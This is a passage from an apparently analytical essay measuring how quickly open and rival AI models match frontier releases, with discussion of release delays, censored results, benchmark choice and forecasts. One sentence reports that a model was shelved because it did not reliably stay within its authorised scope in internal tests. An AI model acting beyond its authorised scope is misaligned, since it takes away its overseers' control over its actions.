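The last row starts with Fable 5, the first model of similar strength to Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic sold to everyone, because Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Moonshot also had a release delay of at least twelve days, since it presented Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The internal interval was therefore at most 241 days.

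OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a shorter documented delay. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests from the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and cyber ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) dates the launch to 3 September, first for a limited set of organisations and over the following days for paying customers. OpenAI therefore held Astra for at least 27 days, and its most advanced cyber features remained limited to a small group of testers.

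OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training, including some for Astra. A training pause delays when the leader reaches a result internally, so rivals really do get closer, while holding back a finished model leaves the lead unchanged but hides it from outsiders. For this reason, AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

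Some models are held back with no end date, and comparisons between models on sale leave them out because, without a general release, there is no public interval to measure. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists three models that went only to selected users in the first five months of 2026: Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. It adds that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been on general sale. In November OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

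Some evidence shows how much the public dates miss. OpenAI has published figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. METR studied progress at Anthropic with access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old speed.

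### Are the delays getting longer?

Cloutier and colleagues address the objection that leading American laboratories spend more time on safety testing than their Chinese rivals, which would make recent catch-up times look shorter than they are. They reply that such delays are not new. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for 218 days. They calculate that only 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Anthropic's release of Fable, even if that training finished in mid-February 2026.

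If those figures are right, release delays cannot explain why recent intervals look shorter. Correcting for the leader's delay would add 218 days to an interval from 2023 but only 114 days to one from 2026, making the decline between them steeper. A participant in the discussion of Claude's delays also thought that periods of internal use had so far stayed about the same or become shorter.

The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so the 114 days run from the end of one model's training to the release of another. Fable 5's own delay was probably shorter, and Claude Mythos Preview's never ended. The starting points may not be equivalent either, because OpenAI seems to have finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022, while February 2026 is when Anthropic had a version ready for staff. Anthropic reports that this model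 went through "substantial post-training", so the 2026 delay could be longer than 114 days if counted from the end of pre-training. Cloutier and colleagues also wrote in August, before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

A delay of constant length can hide more ability if progress speeds up. The best closed models gained about 15.7 ECI points a year between May 2024 and April 2026. At that pace a delay of 114 days is worth

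$$15.7 \times \frac{114}{365} \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

and at 1.9 times the pace it is worth about nine, which is more than the whole gap of eight points that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models in early 2026.

In most recent cases, the time between public announcements understates the leader's real lead, because leaders test for weeks or months before releasing a model, while a follower such as Moonshot may publish soon after training. Two data points are not enough to show that this error has grown since 2023.

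### Results that nobody has matched yet

An average catch-up interval can include only results that someone has matched. Unmatched results, which statisticians call censored, tend to be the ones that take longest to match.

Suppose a researcher collects five landmark results. Rivals matched three of them after 4, 6 and 11 months. The other two are 14 and 20 months old, and nobody has matched them. If the researcher leaves them out, the average is

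$$\frac{4+6+11}{3} = 7 \text{ months}$$

The two unfinished intervals will be at least 14 and 20 months long, so the average for all five is at least

$$\frac{4+6+11+14+20}{5} = 11 \text{ months}$$

Even this average is too low, because it assumes that rivals will match both unmatched results tomorrow. If every unmatched result has the same chance of a match in any given month, the standard estimate divides the total waiting time by the number of matches, which gives $55/3 \approx 18$ months. The median is safer than any of these averages because it stays at 11 months however long rivals take to match the last two results, which have both already gone unmatched for longer than that.

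Censoring can also create a trend where none exists. If half of all landmarks always took 4 months to match and the other half took 12, a researcher in December 2026 would find an average of 8 months for the landmarks of 2023. For those from the spring of 2026, the average would be 4 months, because rivals would have matched only the 4-month half. Catch-up times would seem to have halved although nothing had changed. The backward-looking gap is less vulnerable to this mistake because it grows every day until a better open model appears.

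GPT-6 Astra provides a real example. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 62 days after Astra's launch, it also published a long table of scores, which appears in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Leaving aside Moonshot's internal tests, 36 of the tests have scores for both models. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled or beat Astra on 21 of them and fell short on 15. Some of the results were:

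| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 65.7 | 58.2 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (office documents) | 64.4 | 54.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 38.1 | 68.1 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 39.4 | 65.8 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 74.7 | 100 |
| ExploitGym (cyber) | 20.7 | 42.4 |

An average of the completed intervals would be no more than 62 days, but it would leave out the 15 of 36 tests that Kimi K3.1 Pro had not matched. Those 15 are not a random sample, since they include both cyber tests and seven of the eight tests in which the models had to reason, recall facts or interpret images without tools. Moonshot also chose the tests and reported the scores, so a neutral selection might well include more unmatched tests.

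Astra was only two months old at the time. A few older landmarks went unmatched for much longer. When Cottier finished his study, GPT-3 had probably gone more than 29 months without a clearly better open model, mainly because the volunteers who wanted to share one lacked the compute. Unless OPT-175B counts, no one had strictly replicated GPT-3 either, mostly because few developers had tried.

DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away before anyone had matched it, so nobody can know how long an independent match would have taken. The catch-up to AlphaGo Zero may never have an agreed end date, because no outsider could play against it. Most of these cases were slow, and a list of completed catch-ups would either omit them or give them doubtful end dates.

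### Choosing cases, tests and dates

Journalists and companies tend to quote the quickest case. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts "Within 93 Days" in its headline and mentions only near the end that Amazon's Ergo needed 177 days on the same index. The 93 days are apparently the lag on 3 December, not a catch-up time. The lag was 64 days when the weights came out, so the error made Moonshot look slower than it was. But choosing Moonshot for the headline made open developers in general look faster. The five major open releases in Raschka's list were 107 days behind on average, and his fastest case is 40% below that average.

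The fastest case also gets faster as the number of cases grows. If waiting times follow the constant-chance pattern described above, with an average of $m$ months, the shortest of $n$ waits averages

$$\frac{m}{n} \text{ months}$$

If rivals took 12 months on average to match a landmark and there were two landmarks a year, the quickest match of the year would take about six months. With seven landmarks a year, it would take less than two months. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average since 2025, compared with every 213 days up to 2024, which is roughly an increase from two a year to seven. Record catch-up times should therefore have fallen a good deal even if the typical time had not.

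The choice of test can also make catch-up intervals look shorter. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth among all models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when Moonshot presented it, but 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions go. A developer can claim to have matched a rival by citing only the more favorable result.

Matching a leading model looks easier than it is on saturated tests, where the best models score near the maximum. In Moonshot's table, six leading models, three open and three closed, all score between 91.7% and 96.1% on GPQA Diamond, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On HLE-Diamond, the same models range from 21.6% to 65.8%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 21 points behind Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of its most concrete tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and staff impressions.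 Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from one of its knowledge tests when it rebuilt its index in October.

Astra, the leader, scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test cannot show how much better it could have done. OpenAI also worried that Astra had trained on material about the test, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that developers had recently disclosed in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on the new version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. A rival that reaches 100% on the old test will have matched the published score but not necessarily the ability. Leaked questions also contribute to the gap between public and private test scores, and make a match look earlier than it was.

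A lenient rule for deciding that two models are equal also shortens the interval. Epoch AI's 5% rule shortened it by two months in early 2026. Models with the most uncertain scores benefit most from the rule. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 144.9, but its uncertainty range extends to 159.4, just above the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out seven months later. For most leading models, the range extends only six to nine points above the score. If Qwen3-Max were an open model, the rule might match it with closed models that are far better on the available evidence.

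Catch-up intervals also look shorter when a match is dated from the follower's announcement instead of the model's release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before it published the weights. At that point the model had 55 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three behind Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open or soon-to-be-open model had scored so highly against the frontier. By the time anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis had replaced the index with one on which the gap was much wider, and Google had released a stronger closed model.

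The announced model may also be better than the one people can download. According to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of the open version. The original model solved 90.5% of the problems in one of Moonshot's internal cyber tests, and the open version solved 81.0%. Anyone who uses the original model's scores to date when open models caught up in cyber ability credits the open version with some ability it does not have.

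### Biases that lengthen the interval

Anyone who tests only the public weights of Moonshot's weaker open version will also overestimate how far Moonshot's researchers are behind OpenAI's. Followers that publish late, as DeepMind did with Gopher, create a similar error. A researcher who assumes that only leaders hold back results will therefore overcorrect and estimate catch-up intervals that are too long.

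The largest known error of this kind comes from rivals that were not trying to catch up. Most of the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B had passed before Meta started the project, so the interval mostly reflects how long a company with enough money took to decide that an open copy was worth having. Such an interval correctly measures how long a customer waited for an open model, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a determined rival could have built one.

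Measuring from the leader's announcement instead of its model's public release lengthens the interval if the interval ends when the public can use the follower's model. For o3, this adds almost four months.

Tests can also miss a match, making the measured lag too long, if they are held as rarely as CASP or if a model has taken too few of them for Epoch AI to rate it. The lag looks longer, too, when faulty hosting lowers open models' scores, and when the top score among the more numerous closed models is partly luck (the winner's curse).

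The table lists each bias and its effect on the measured interval. Most of the effect sizes come from a single case, so they cannot be added up into one correction.

| Source of error | Measured interval becomes | Size where known |
|---|---|---|
| The leader holds a finished model back | shorter | up to 7.2 months for GPT-4; at least 27 days for GPT-6 Astra; no end date for Claude Mythos Preview |
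| Unmatched results drop out of the average | shorter | 7 months instead of at least 11 in the invented example; 15 of 36 tests for GPT-6 Astra |
| People quote the fastest case | shorter | 64 days, against an average of 107 for Raschka's five releases |
| The rule for a match is lenient | shorter | 2 months in Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 |
| The test is saturated | shorter | unknown |
| Test questions are public | shorter | up to about 4 months, part of which may reflect different subjects |
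| The follower's announcement counts as its release | shorter | 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 2 months for Gemini Ultra |
| The leader's announcement counts as its release | longer | almost 4 months for o3 |
| The follower publishes late | longer | 12 months for Gopher |
| The follower weakens its public model | longer | 81.0% instead of 90.5% on one cyber test; effect in months unknown |
| Capable rivals do not try | longer | about 17 of the 23 months before OPT-175B |
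| Tests are infrequent, missing or badly run | longer | up to 2 years for CASP; otherwise unknown |

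## Whether the intervals have shrunk since 2016

Catch-up times can show a meaningful trend only if they are all measured the same way. Each interval in the table below starts on the day the public first saw the landmark result, whether in a match, a paper, an announcement or a release. It ends on the day a rival first publicly showed a result at that level or, when the rival is an open model, on the day anyone could download the trained model. Internal dates don't count, so Gopher, which DeepMind kept private for a year, does not end the GPT-3 interval.

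| Landmark | First match by any rival (months) | First open match (months) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 15 March 2016 | 11.0 (Fine Art) | 25.6 (ELF OpenGo) |
| AlphaGo Zero, 19 October 2017 | 6.4 (ELF OpenGo, probably) | 6.4 (ELF OpenGo, probably) |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 12 (HyperCLOVA, perhaps) | more than 29 |
| AlphaFold 2, 30 November 2020 | about 24 (OpenFold) | about 24 (OpenFold) |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 11.7 (Claude 3 Opus) | 16.3 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
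| AlphaFold 3, 8 May 2024 | about 4 (Chai-1, by its developer's account) | about 6 (Boltz-1, by its developers' account) |
| o1, 12 September 2024 | 4.3 (DeepSeek-R1) | 4.3 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 1 (GPT-5.2) | 4.8 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 0.1 (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Some of these matches are much better supported than others. R1 equalled o1 in mathematics and contest programming but not in factual knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, but in Moonshot's own table, which ITHome printed, it matched or beat Fable 5.1 on only 24 of the 36 outside tests that had scores for both models. It trailed on both outside cybersecurity tests. GPT-6 Astra counts as a match for Fable 5.1 because Artificial Analysis ranks it higher.

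### How much depends on the choice of cases

Both columns fall. To measure how fast the open column falls, suppose the interval shrinks by the same proportion every year. Its logarithm should then follow a straight line:

$$\log_2 m = a - \frac{t}{h}$$

Here $m$ is the number of months until the first open match, $t$ is the date of the landmark in years, $a$ is a constant, and $h$ is the number of years the interval takes to halve. GPT-3's interval enters the calculation as 29 months, the least it can be. Fitting the line to different sets of landmarks gives these results:

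| Landmarks included | Years for the interval to halve |
|---|---|
| All nine | 3.8 |
| All except AlphaGo Zero | 2.8 |
| All except Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.0 |
| All except any one of the other seven | 3.7 to 4.2 |
| Only GPT-3 and later | 1.7 |

The interval shrinks in all of these fits, so the trend does not depend on any single case. How fast it shrinks is less certain. With all nine landmarks, the 95% range for the halving time runs from two years to several decades, and even that range depends on treating the nine as a random sample of landmarks, which they are not.

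Starting from GPT-3 instead of the Go programs makes the decline look more than twice as fast. GPT-3 has the longest interval in the open column, so almost any later case would look quick by comparison. Facebook released ELF OpenGo in 2018, 6.4 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, which is only about two months longer than DeepSeek took with R1. One could argue for leaving out Go because it is a narrower problem than language, but the claim would then be that catch-up times for language models have shrunk since 2020, a year when hardly anyone was trying to build an open one.

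Claude Fable 5.1, at the other end, is a doubtful entry. GPT-4 and o1 are in the table because they were famous, but Fable 5.1 is there because Raschka looked back from Kimi K3.1 Pro for the first closed model at its level. That method guaranteed a match and made a recent one likely. GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Fable 5.1, would have been at least as natural a choice. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index in late October, against Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46, and no open model had matched it on that index by early December.

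In the first column, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each went 11 to 12 months before a rival matched them, so the interval for the best-known landmarks stayed about the same between 2016 and 2024. It fell steeply afterwards, but the last two entries are hardly catch-up times. The companies were working in parallel, as with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so these intervals measure how close together the companies were.

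Without those two cases, the remaining evidence that rivals in general have become faster is Chai-1, which its own developer tested, and R1, which matched o1 on some tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first rival to pass the full o1 on the ECI, in late March 2025. That was 6.4 months after OpenAI announced o1, the same interval as ELF OpenGo's.

The parallel releases still reflect a real change. When GPT-4 came out, no other company had a model close to it, but since late 2025 at least two companies have usually had models of about the same strength. A customer who wants a second supplier now waits days or weeks, though this doesn't show that anyone can copy a breakthrough that quickly.

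### SemiAnalysis's three eras

The landmarks in the table also differ in which tests were used to judge whether a rival had caught up, and in who ran them. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis address this by retesting language models. They argue that fitting a single line through all the years is a mistake because each benchmark is specific to its period, so they divide the history into three eras and choose a set of tests for each.

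The first-era tests were school mathematics problems, short programming tasks, trivia questions and a harder version of MMLU. The third-era tests were longer jobs done with tools, such as software engineering and web research. The team ran most of the tests itself and took the remaining scores from Artificial Analysis and a software-engineering leaderboard. It ran the open models with the software, hardware and settings of their release dates. It combined the scores into the composites quoted earlier, in which 100 is the era's best result on each test.

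The interval runs from the first closed model of the era to the first open model to match it. The 16.8 months in the first row start on 1 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Months | Average time between closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8 | 213 days |
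| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | o1-preview | R1-0528 | 8.5 | 120 days |
| Agentic, from 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 51 days |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models need half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before, a pattern they call "remarkably consistent". The initial gap has also shrunk. Llama 2 70B, the first open model to come near the frontier, scored 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, while R1 was 12.1 points behind at release.

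This is the strongest evidence for shrinkage, since the same people ran most of the tests in the same way. The trend itself consists of three numbers, though, and each depends on a choice that could reasonably have gone differently:

- In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, which is far more than it needed. An earlier model had probably caught up already. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, is above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the ECI, so it had almost certainly passed GPT-3.5 Turbo. That makes the interval 13.6 months.
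- In the second era, R1 itself counts as the match on Raschka's index, after 4.3 months. On SemiAnalysis's harder tests it does not.
- In the third era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the team's own tests and came out within weeks of it. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the start of the era. GLM-5.2 needed six months to pass GPT-5.2, a figure the team also reports.

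With two options for each of the three eras, there are eight possible series. The published series is the only one in which the interval halves twice, counting anything from 40% to 60% of the previous interval as a halving. In the four series that use R1, the third interval is longer than the second. In all eight, the third is less than half the first, so the overall decline depends much less on the choice of options than the regular halving does.

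The team also drew the boundaries between eras in August 2026, after seeing how each had turned out. It defines an era as beginning when a leading laboratory jumps ahead. The agentic era could instead have begun in May 2025, with the general release of Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, which would have given it a different first model. The pattern also does not imply that the gap will close for good, because each new era reopens it.

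Estimates of how quickly Kimi K3 caught up with closed models vary with the test. Cloutier and colleagues say it may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, which would mean that an open model matched Fable 5 in under two months, though they still prefer Fable for their own work. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 matched only a closed model from April, not Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind and noted that an unofficial ECI score put it exactly on the trend for Chinese models. Moonshot had also made the model much larger than its previous ones, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and he expects it to be a while before the company can gain from another increase like that.

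A separate count by the analyst firm RedMonk also suggests that the intervals have shrunk. According to its *Open and Closed* (2026), open models took 13 to 18 months to match GPT-4, depending on the test, and two to seven months to match GPT-4o. They matched Claude Opus 4.6 in three months on GPQA Diamond and in one month on SWE-bench Verified.

RedMonk warns that developers reported most of these scores themselves, with no standard method. GPT-4o was also barely better than GPT-4, which explains much of the first drop. RedMonk is wrong that R1 led every open and closed model on GPQA Diamond at launch. By the developers' own figures, o1 had scored almost six points higher four months earlier. RedMonk also found that open models then took almost a year to match Gemini on that test, much longer than the general trend suggests.

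### A forecast for 3 December 2026

Around June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, projected when the lag would reach zero if it kept shrinking steadily. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin fitted a straight line to the backward-looking gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Dborin, 2026). The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026.

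He did not believe the result. Artificial Analysis publishes 18 measures for these models, so he repeated the calculation for each and averaged them. The average lag stayed almost constant over the whole period, at just under five months. On the coding index, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other measures the lag had grown moderately. The decline in the headline figure therefore depended heavily on coding.

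The lag did not change unusually on the forecast date, when Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind. He used the Progress Index rather than the forecast's index, but the best open model was also far below the leader on the forecast's index in late November.

A straight line is a poor way to forecast when the gap will close, because the date depends so much on the latest model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measured the lag on the same index and found that it peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024. A line from that peak to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, reaches zero in September 2026. A line to GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June, reaches zero in late March 2027, so eight weeks of new data move the forecast by half a year. Starting at the peak also exaggerates the slope, since an unusually wide gap will tend to narrow even if the typical gap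 stays the same.

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* includes a similar forecast from Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, who says that what took ten months now takes four, and "soon there won't be a gap at all". His figures come from AISI's cyber tests, but he compares the top of the 2025 range (six to ten months) with the bottom of the 2026 range (four to seven months). The midpoint fell by much less, from eight months to five and a half.

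### What faster releases do to the measurements

SemiAnalysis's intervals shrank by almost three-quarters, while Dborin's average stayed flat. Release schedules may explain part of the disagreement, since they affect the two kinds of measurement in opposite ways.

Suppose closed laboratories improve steadily and release their best model every $R$ days, and that an open developer is really $L$ days behind what they have internally. When the open model comes out, it equals what the closed laboratories had $L$ days ago. The public saw that level only at the next closed release, on average $R/2$ days later. The backward-looking gap is therefore about

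$$L - \frac{R}{2}$$

If the true lag is 240 days, the measured gap is about 134 days when closed releases are 213 days apart, 180 days when they are 120 days apart, and 215 days when they are 51 days apart. More frequent closed releases thus increase the measured gap by more than half, even though the true lag hasn't changed. A flat series such as Dborin's could therefore hide some progress by open developers.

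An interval that runs forward from a landmark depends on how often open models come out. The open developer reaches the landmark's level after $L$ days but shows it only at its next release. If open releases are $R'$ days apart, the measured interval is about

$$L + \frac{R'}{2}$$

Even if the true lag stays at 120 days, the interval falls from about 227 days to about 146 when the gap between open releases shrinks from 213 days to 51. SemiAnalysis counted releases only from the two leading closed companies, so nobody can subtract this effect from its trend. But if open developers sped up their releases as much as closed ones did, the effect could account for a good part of the decline.

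A lag of a few months also spans more releases when releases are more frequent. Dividing SemiAnalysis's intervals by the time between closed releases gives 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. Counted that way, open models were no closer in 2026 than in 2024. Releases vary in how much progress they represent, so this is only a rough check on the intervals in months.

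A better check uses the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's fit, as Tom's Hardware reports it, has closed models' time horizons doubling every 5.5 months and open models 4.4 months behind. The closed horizon is then longer by a factor of

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.7$$

If the lag stays at 4.4 months, the ratio between the task lengths that closed and open models can handle stays the same, but the difference in hours grows. When closed models can do ten-hour tasks, open models can do tasks of about 5.7 hours, a difference of about four hours. Eleven months later, closed models can do 40-hour tasks and open models 23-hour ones, a difference of 17 hours. Mozilla expects open models to do better than this, because in its fit the task length they can handle doubles faster than it does for closed models.

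When closed models improve faster, the same lag in months leaves open models further behind in capability. If closed models' time horizons doubled twice as fast, every 2.75 months, a 4.4-month lag would mean a threefold difference in task length. On the ECI, a four-month lag equalled about 3.3 points at the average pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 5.2 at the pace from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 Pro. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, saying "the months are denser now" although he thought it was fewer months behind than earlier open models had been.
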